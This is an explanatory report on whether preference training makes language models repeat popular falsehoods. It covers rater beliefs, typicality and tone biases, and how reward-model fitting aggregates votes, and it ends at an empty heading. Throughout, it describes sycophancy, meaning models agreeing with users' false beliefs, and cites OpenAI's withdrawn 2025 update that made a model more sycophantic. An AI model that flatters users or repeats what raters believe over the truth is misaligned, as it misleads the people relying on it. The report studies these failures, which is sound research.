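# Do language models trained on human preferences learn to defer to majority belief instead of truth?

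## The fallacy and the training method

An argument from popularity has the form "claim T is true because most people in group G accept it". Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also rely on people's opinions in training. They ask many people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to give more answers of the kind those people choose. If most of those people share a false belief, the training may reward the model for repeating it.

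### The argument from popularity

Suppose a parent at a birthday party says that the cake will leave the children unable to concentrate. Another guest asks how the parent can be sure, and the parent replies that everybody knows it. Here T is the claim that sugar makes children less attentive, and G is people in general. The parent is wrong about sugar but not far off about how many people share the belief. In *Dispelling the Myth*, a survey of American adults about the brain and learning, 59% of the general public accepted that children are less attentive after sugary drinks and snacks, a statement the researchers scored as false.

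The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists the ad populum fallacy (Latin for "to the people") among the core fallacies of introductory logic textbooks. It differs from the misuse of authority only in that the arguer appeals to common opinion instead of a particular expert. The premise of such an argument is often untrue. Even a true premise may give the conclusion little support, because the general public holds authoritative opinions on few subjects. According to Lander University's *Ad Populum*, a page from a logic course, the argument normally fails without direct, relevant evidence for the conclusion.

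"Normally" allows for exceptions, and philosophers disagree about when the number of people who accept a claim is evidence for it. In this report, "argument from popularity" means any reasoning of the form above, good or bad, and "ad populum fallacy" means only the cases where acceptance gives no adequate support for the conclusion. The Stanford entry's example concerns conduct (everyone else has a car and can drive, so you should too), but the worry about language models is mostly about claims of fact, whose truth doesn't depend on opinion.

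### From votes to a trained model

The classic method of training language models on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022.

A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. A short round of instruction tuning, on roughly 10,000 examples in InstructGPT's case, then teaches the model the question-and-answer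 format.

Next, the developer collects prompts, has the model write two or more answers to each, and asks raters which is better. A preference vote is one rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. The raters are often crowd-workers, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues note in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that some developers also use judgements generated by another AI system.

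Votes on a few tens of thousands of prompts cannot cover everything a user might ask, so the developer trains a reward model on those votes. The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model, retrained to give any answer a single score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to raise the scores of answers that raters chose and lower the scores of those they rejected. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

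The last stage is optimisation. The language model generates answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The base policy is the model's distribution of answers before this stage, and a penalty usually stops the training from moving too far away from it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a method pushes answers towards high scores. A developer can also apply it without further training, by having the model draft several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

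In this sequence, an answer is checked against the facts only if the raters check it. A rater who knows the subject or looks it up can vote for the true answer because it is true, but a rater with a false belief can vote just as sincerely for the false one, and both votes enter the data in the same form.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components. It became common in openly published recipes from late 2023, after several teams found that it needed a lower learning rate. The model still learns from the votes, so the change matters less for the present question than it might seem. The term "preference training" covers both methods.

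### Signals other than votes

Some developers now combine preference training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from autumn 2024, was trained first on about a million instruction-tuning examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, reversed the emphasis. Its developers started with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and added reward models for general preferences only in a final stage, alongside more checkable problems.

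Training recipes became more complex again in 2026. Several developers now train separate specialist models, each with a lot of reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training for ChatGPT and Claude still comes from human votes.

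OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly describes how the company trains its models. It uses several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and judged that the new signal had probably contributed.

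Rewards based on checkable answers help most with mathematics and code. A developer could also write an answer key for a question about the brain, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no such key. Lambert describes preference training as a way to teach qualities that are hard to quantify, especially style, so in that sense its effect on factual claims is a side effect.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a bad reward means different things under the two methods. If a proof checker or a set of software tests gives higher rewards to wrong answers, somebody specified the check badly. A reward model that does the same may have no such defect, because its developers built it to reflect what a population of raters prefers, and its higher rewards for wrong answers may reflect those preferences accurately.

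### The ten-per-cent question

To illustrate the training process, suppose a user asks a model whether people use only ten per cent of their brains. They do not. Damage to almost any region of the brain impairs some ability, and scans show activity throughout the organ, even during sleep. The brain also uses up to 20% of the body's energy, though it makes up only about 2% of body weight, which would be strange if most of it sat idle.

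Suppose that the model writes two equally long, clear and polite answers to this question. One falsely says that people use only about ten per cent of their brains, and the other correctly says that they use virtually all of them. The developer shows the pair to a large pool of raters, 60% of whom believe the false claim. Unless stated otherwise, the user has given no hint of a personal opinion.

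The 60% is invented. It supplies a false majority of a definite size, so that the later arithmetic has something to work on, and it describes what the raters believe before any of them has voted. Real figures vary a great deal with the group:

| Group surveyed | Share accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| American general public | 36% |
| American educators | 33% |
| Americans who had taken many neuroscience courses | 14% |
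| Brazilians with college degrees | 59% |
| University teachers in Ecuador | 72.8% |

The American figures come from *Dispelling the Myth*, whose respondents were volunteers with at least some college education, so the share in the whole population may well be different. The Brazilian figure comes from an older survey summarised in *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy*. The last figure comes from *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, by Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026). They asked 269 teachers about a looser statement, that humans use only a small part of the brain, and warn that their sample does not represent the country's faculty as a whole.

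Even with those reservations, we can see from these results why the argument has to specify the group G. A popular error is a false claim that most people in the relevant group believe. The ten-per-cent claim is a popular error among the Ecuadorian teachers but, going by these volunteers, not among Americans. If a developer hired raters resembling the American sample, most of them would be right about this claim but might be wrong about the next one. In the same survey, 76% of the general public thought that seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia, which the researchers also scored as false.

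### Four explanations for one wrong answer

If the trained model tells a user that people use ten per cent of their brains, the cause may be majority deference. That is, the model gives the answer most raters believe, regardless of what the user believes or what is true. But at least three other causes could produce the same answer.

Researchers have studied sycophancy the most. Sharma and colleagues describe it as matching the user's beliefs rather than the truth, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) calls a popular definition in the literature. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests for it using only the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic because the claim is wrong. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been accurate.

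Some writers use "sycophancy" more broadly. Sharma and colleagues, for example, also apply it to any unwanted seeking of human approval, which would make majority deference a kind of sycophancy. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates deference to the beliefs of the person in the conversation from deference to the beliefs of the raters. If a neuroscientist tells the model that people use nearly all of the brain, a purely sycophantic model would agree, while a purely majority-deferring one would repeat the myth that people use only a small part of it.

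The model may also have learned the error in pretraining. Some web pages repeat the ten-per-cent claim and others debunk it, and a network trained to predict such text can reproduce either. If the model did learn the error this way, it was in the base policy before any rater voted.

A model may also agree with a user because it doesn't know the answer and the user seems to. That gives it some reason to agree, but the result is easy to confuse with sycophancy, so experimenters try to rule out ignorance. Sharma and colleagues checked that each chatbot could name the poets of 15 famous poems before writing 300 prompts in which the user credited a poem to someone else. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even when the experimenters swap the options around. Its sycophancy rate is the share of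 those questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy likewise excludes errors that the model makes even when the prompt signals no opinion.

In their pure forms, the four explanations predict different answers to the ten-per-cent question:

| Explanation | User gives no opinion | User believes the myth | User rejects the myth | Base policy, no opinion given |
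|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority deference learned from votes | False | False | False | False less often |
| Sycophancy | True | False | True | Not decisive |
| Error from pretraining text | False | False | False | False just as often |
| Ignorance | Unstable | Unstable, may follow the user | Unstable, may follow the user | Unstable |

Real models will mix these. Majority deference and pretraining error are the hardest pair to separate, because raters and the people who write web pages share many of the same myths. Changing the user's stated opinion doesn't help distinguish the two, but a comparison with the base policy does. A stricter test would train two copies of one model on votes from different pools of raters, the first with beliefs like those of the Ecuadorian teachers and the second with beliefs like those of the Americans who had studied neuroscience. The first copy should repeat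 a myth more often than the second if the model learns the myth from the votes, but the choice of raters should make no difference if the myth comes only from the pretraining text.

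## What a rater's preference vote records

A preference vote records which answer the rater chose and may also record how strongly the rater preferred it, but developers do not always use the strength of the preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early training method at Anthropic that dropped the votes expressing the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. A vote also does not record the rater's reasons, so one cast for an answer's phrasing counts as much as one cast for its facts.

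In the ten-per-cent example, the two answers were equally long, clear and polite. Real pairs usually differ in several ways, and any difference can sway a vote.

### The rater's own belief

Telling raters to reward truthful answers does not help when a rater believes the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, because that rater thinks the false answer is true.

Comparing raters with one another does not reveal a false belief that most of them share, and such a belief would raise their rate of agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback for text generation, points out that all the annotators of an item can agree and still be mistaken. Developers nevertheless report agreement as a sign of good data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that raters agreed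 with each other about 73% of the time and calls this quite high.

The evidence that beliefs affect votes is mostly indirect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite research in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which texts they labelled toxic. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's stated view. Attitudes also mattered in a task with objective answers. When annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reviewed labels suggested by an AI system, those who liked AI less were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong labels. A more direct test would be to ask raters whether they believe a list of myths and, some weeks later, have them choose between pairs of answers on the same subjects.

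### Familiar wording

Many raters will have no firm belief about the brain but still have to choose. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process, and that they give less critical thought to information that fits what they already think. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) build on these findings in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper about why preference training makes models' answers so uniform. They propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour conventional text even when it is no better than the alternative.

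The researchers express the idea as a formula for the reward r that an answer y to a prompt x earns from raters:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term, r_true, is how well the answer actually does its job. The second measures how typical the answer is, using π_ref(y | x), the probability that a pretrained model without preference training assigns to it. This probability is higher for text that resembles the model's pretraining data. The weight α is how much raters care about typicality, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward text for being familiar as well as for its quality.

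To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of answers of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately, and formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance would explain. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another pretrained model, GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, or roughly from 41% to 59%, when it went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical.

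That is a large effect, but two answers with the same correctness rating are not always equally correct. If the raters share a myth, they may give a false answer the same correctness rating as a true one, and the pair then counts as matched. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity adds to an answer's appeal beyond its perceived correctness, but it can't show whether familiarity also makes false claims seem correct, which matters more here.

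Zhang and colleagues also estimated α from all 28,283 available pairs, adjusting statistically for correctness, and got slightly lower values of 0.46 to 0.49. In a second check, they tested five pretrained models on four preference datasets, and the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This check is weaker because it did not hold correctness fixed and one of the datasets contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

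Typicality bias should help a popular error only where the false version is also the more usual text. The ten-per-cent claim has a stock phrasing, so a pretrained model may well assign it a higher probability than the correction, but some debunkings have stock phrasings too.

AI judges, which some developers use in place of human raters, may not share the bias. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small models choose between short stories at different stages of training. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. The researchers put the increase at no more than about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories were shown. These results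 come from small models judging short fiction, so they may not hold for a large model judging a familiar falsehood.

### A confident tone

The best-known experiment on tone, from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used five models that are now several generations old. The researchers added hidden instructions to the models' prompts. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline condition had no extra instruction. The models wrote 1,500 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

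One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. Changing a model's tone might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers marked errors in 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone of the answers | Share in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Share in which the researchers did |
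|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No extra instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

The percentages are rough. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five conditions, each of the researchers' figures rests on about 60. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so had fewer claims to get wrong. That would explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers reported more.

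More assertive answers also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run the other way, with good answers striking people as more assertive. In their separate experiment on 900 answers, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

Citations can also make an answer seem authoritative. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's appeal (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

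Other voters have been more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. They also favored longer answers less strongly than Search Arena's voters did, with a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly found that people judging answers to another set of research questions marked them down if the citations in the text did not match the reference list. The effect of apparent authority on votes seems to depend a good deal on who is voting and what they are judging.

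A confident tone can make any error, whether popular or obscure, harder for raters to notice. It would favour popular errors in particular if models stated myths more confidently than corrections. This is plausible because a myth often fits in one unqualified sentence, while an accurate correction may need a caveat. However, the experiment on tone did not compare myths with other mistakes.

### Time and means for checking

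The crowdworkers who missed so many errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They may have missed errors partly because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers. The workers who gave only an overall score earned half as much per pair and could use whatever criteria they thought important.

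Raters may also avoid extra work. The annotators in *Bias in the Loop* showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported when reporting them meant more work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

In their published instructions, developers ask raters for truthfulness but make little provision for checking it. In 2022, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer and told them that "lying isn't helpful". Its researchers say this is presumably why their models became somewhat more honest. But they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which the workers could have discovered with one click. The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition. They also selected workers for the quality of their writing, not the accuracy of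 their votes, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

OpenAI used about 40 contractors to rate InstructGPT's answers, and screened them for sensitivity to different groups and the ability to spot harmful text. The contractors could mark an answer as containing made-up information, or a hallucination. When aims conflicted, OpenAI's instructions put helpfulness to the user first for the votes used in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. The researchers said that the second order was what they really cared about, but that using it in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

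Both sets of instructions are more than four years old, and current ones may be stricter. Some votes come from people who don't have to check anything. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Its visitors are unpaid and need no account. They type any question they like, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer.

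Giving raters the relevant source might help them prefer correct answers. In a small test reported in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight annotators compared pairs of answers with the source material available. They had a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and it agreed with a separate correctness score in 41 of those 57 (72%). In the other 16, they preferred the answer with the lower correctness score. Nobody voted without the source, so we can't know how much it helped.

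### Votes that raters would not repeat

Some votes depend largely on when the rater casts them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. They repeated 74% of the preferences they had first rated "much better", but only 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". Dropping the weakest votes, as Anthropic did, should therefore remove some of the instability, but far from all of it.

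Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the judgements used in training do not express a preference that existed before the question. They use two concepts from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion but replies anyway. For example, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

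In one dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the researchers removed the raters with the most inconsistent scores, the majority label changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The change was this large because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a scale of 100, than the more consistent half. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, since the researchers also found it among people who passed attention checks.

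So a majority label can depend on which raters a developer keeps. The new labels aren't necessarily correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models. Their data are also scores for harm and quality, not votes on factual claims, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

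Checking raters for consistency does little to filter out popular errors. A person who firmly believes the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains will vote for it today and again in three days, and so will pass any consistency test. Removing only the undecided raters could even give the believers a larger share of the votes.

### Shared working conditions

Raters may also share biases because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could change what raters reward. Suppose that raters cast 20% of the votes under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The average probability of choosing that kind of answer then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, and collecting more votes under the same conditions will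 not remove the shift.

If raters who share an employer or a schedule tend to make the same errors, a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements of any two people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise but does not bias it.

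All these numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but has no data from raters, and it acknowledges that the correlation among preference raters is still unmeasured. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, a related but different job. The paper predicts that strained raters will prefer emotionally validating answers to people in distress, with little change on neutral requests for information. Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives no reason to expect more votes for the ten-per-cent myth.

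However, the arithmetic applies to false beliefs. If 60% of a population believes the myth, hiring more raters from it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong majority.

### What can change a 60% majority

If all the raters in the example vote according to their beliefs, the false answer gets 60% of the votes. The other influences change that share in different ways:

| Assumption about the raters | Votes for the false answer |
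|---|---|
| All vote according to their beliefs | 60% |
| 30% vote at random, the rest by belief | 57% |
| The false answer is more familiar by one standard deviation | 68% |
| The true answer is more familiar by one standard deviation | 51% |
| A quarter of the believers check and change their vote | 45% |

The two familiarity rows use the lower of Zhang and colleagues' estimates, in which an increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42. It is unknown whether the effect would be this large for a myth.

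Random votes pull the result towards an even split, but on average they can't turn a majority for the false answer into a majority for the true one. Raters swayed by familiarity or confidence favour the popular error only when it is also the more familiar or more assertive answer. Raters without a settled view may choose at random, but if they all go by what sounds familiar, their votes will lean the same way.

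Checking is the only influence in the table that reverses the majority. If the other raters keep voting for the true answer, that answer wins when more than one in six of the believers look up the claim, find a reliable source and vote accordingly.

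## How pooled votes become one reward

Suppose again that 60% of the votes favour the false answer about the brain. The reward model has to turn that split into a score for each answer.

### From a vote share to a score

The fitting usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. As Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note, it began as a tool for matching players in games. Chess ratings use the same idea: the larger the difference between two players' ratings, the more likely the higher-rated player is to win. Applied to answers, the formula is

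P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the sigmoid function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

The developer knows the votes and wants the scores, so the fitting runs the formula backwards. Each vote contributes a loss:

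loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss for a vote is close to zero if the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large if it scores much lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all the votes.

For the ten-per-cent question, let d be the reward gap, meaning the score of the false answer minus the score of the true one. Then 60% of the votes contribute a loss of −ln σ(d) each, and 40% contribute −ln σ(−d), so the average loss is

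L(d) = −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d)

| Reward gap d | Average loss |
|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0.754 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.927 |

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which is at d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A larger gap would fit the majority's votes better, but the extra loss on the other 40% would outweigh the gain. If a quarter of the believers checked the claim and changed their votes, the false answer's share would fall to 45% and the gap to ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, which favours the true answer.

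Collecting more votes makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If the votes are independent, the estimate should fall within these ranges 95% of the time:

| Votes on the pair | Range of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

As the number of votes grows, the ranges narrow around a gap of 0.41. The reward would favour the true answer only if the gap were below zero. With 100 votes, there is still a small chance of that happening by luck, but with 10,000 there is practically none.

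The formula also assumes that raters share one underlying set of scores and disagree because each vote reports it with some random error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a common truth. But a 60/40 split could come from a population in which 60% are certain of the myth and 40% are certain that it is wrong, or from one in which everybody is unsure and leans slightly towards the myth. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases, and a neuroscientist's vote counts as much as the vote of someone who is guessing.

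Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but isn't part of the reward model's input. A rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers combine the votes anonymously. In the paper's invented example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American scholarship for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose much more than the rest gain in convenience, but the votes don't record that difference.

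### Pooling without a count

The example so far has assumed many votes on one pair of answers, but many datasets have only one vote per pair. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment on most of InstructGPT's comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses another dataset in which most comparisons have a single labeller. *ResponseRank* (2025) simulates typical data collection by randomly keeping one of the four votes on each pair in the MultiPref dataset. Theoretical work often assumes a single vote too. In the model used by *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), one randomly chosen rater answers each comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses MultiPref together with another exception, HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters for each of its 12,000 pairs.

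A single vote doesn't show whether most raters would agree with it. If each answer had its own independent score, training on one vote would push the gap between the two answers' scores towards infinity, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. But a reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so raising one answer's score also raises the scores of similar answers.

Suppose that 1,000 users ask about the ten-per-cent claim in slightly different words, and that one rater votes on each pair of answers. About 600 of the votes go to the myth. The reward model is trained on nearly identical pairs with conflicting votes, and it has no information about who cast which vote. Its loss is lowest when it scores the myth about 0.41 higher on every pair. The reward then reflects the majority's belief, even though each pair received only one vote.

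Sun and Shen examine why this should work when each answer is compared with so few others. They give the practice a theoretical basis by deriving a rate at which a neural network's scores converge as the data grow. The scores still converge to a description of the votes.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems collect several votes on each pair of answers but keep only the majority's choice as the label, discarding the split as noise. This exaggerates the majority's lead, even though the raters' beliefs haven't changed. If 60% of raters believe the myth and the developer takes the majority of five votes on each pair, the myth gets about 68% of the labels, and the fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. With the majority of 101 votes, it gets about 98% of the labels, and the gap is about 3.9.

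### A hedge can beat the majority's answer

With two answers, the one that most raters prefer always gets the higher reward. But developers often collect more than two, as with InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked four to nine at a time. With three or more, the highest reward can go to an answer that would lose a straight vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a reward model to pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, a term from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on extreme scores, which ensures that a best fit exists.

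Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case without the penalty. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates.

To see how this can depart from majority rule, add a third answer to the ten-per-cent question:

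- F, the falsehood: people use only ten per cent of their brains.
- H, a hedge: the ten-per-cent figure is popular, but scientists have questioned it.
- T, the blunt truth: people use virtually all of their brains.

Suppose that 60% of raters believe the myth and rank the answers F, H, T, because the hedge contradicts them less than the blunt truth does. The other 40% know better but like a cautious tone, and rank them H, T, F. F then beats H by 60% to 40% and beats T by the same margin, so it wins every pairwise vote it takes part in. The average win rates come out differently:

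| Answer | Win rate against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| F | 60% against H, 60% against T | 60% |
| H | 40% against F, 100% against T | 70% |
| T | 40% against F, 0% against H | 20% |

H gets the highest reward. If the developer samples the three pairs equally often, H's fitted score is about 0.31 above F's, and F's is about 1.24 above T's. The fitted formula predicts that 58% of raters prefer H to F, but 60% prefer F to H. A single score per answer can't match all three results, so the fit reverses one of them.

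Adding the hedge also widens F's lead over T from 0.41 to 1.24, although the same 60% of raters prefer F to T. The blunt truth loses every comparison with the hedge, and those losses lower its score relative to every other answer. So the reward here departs from majority rule, but in a way that helps the cautious answer and leaves the plain correction further behind.

The result depends on how many informed raters prefer the hedge to the blunt truth. If all of them ranked the blunt truth first, H would win only half of its comparisons on average, and F would have the highest win rate. With these numbers, H has a higher win rate than F only if more than half of the informed raters (more than 20% of all raters) prefer the hedge.

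The result also depends on which answers the model writes, because Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count relative to the distribution from which the developer draws answers for comparison. H leads because it beats T by a wide margin, but if T makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, F has the higher average. That could easily happen with a model that already repeats the myth and seldom writes the correction.

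Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose the model writes one hedge (H), one blunt truth and four versions of the falsehood (F) that raters find equally good. Each version of F now wins 54% of its comparisons on average, counting those with the other versions as ties, and H wins 52%, even though the raters' beliefs about the brain haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the standard fit has this weakness in general. They expect it to matter especially for language models, because a model tends to produce many near-copies of the answers it gives most often.

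Taking the majority vote on each pair before the fit would also restore F to first place. The Copeland rule ranks answers by the number of pairwise votes they win, which gives F two wins, H one and T none. A step in data preparation that looks purely technical can therefore determine whether a popular error or a hedge gets the highest reward.

### How closely real rewards follow the theorem

Real datasets are finite, and real reward models cannot give every answer an arbitrary score. Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They numbered options from 0 to 1, and everybody valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued each option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value still equalled its number. A method that averaged values would rank option 0.9 above option 0.7. By Borda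 count, option 0.9 drops to about the level of option 0.4, because half the population places it at the bottom. The fitted scores closely matched the Borda count.

Their second test used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some votes were for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and recorded how often the harmful answer scored higher. This happened 52% of the time with a reward model trained only on helpfulness votes, 4% with one trained only on harmlessness votes, and 25% with one trained on both. This fits the idea that pooling produces a compromise between groups of votes, though most other ways of averaging would also give a figure between 4% and 52%.

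The shared parameters that let a reward model generalise can also stop the theorem from holding. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the best-fitting weights can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the unanimous pair may have little effect on the total loss. The failure could lower the score of a popular error as easily as that of a correction.

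Sometimes raters have no majority favourite. If a third of them rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that no reward model can represent such a cycle. They also show that, with at least three raters and under a fairly general model of how people rank things, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. Two answers can't form a cycle, so the problem doesn't arise when raters choose only between the myth and the correction. It can arise with more answers, when they also differ in length, tone and detail and raters weigh these differently.

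### Condorcet's jury theorem

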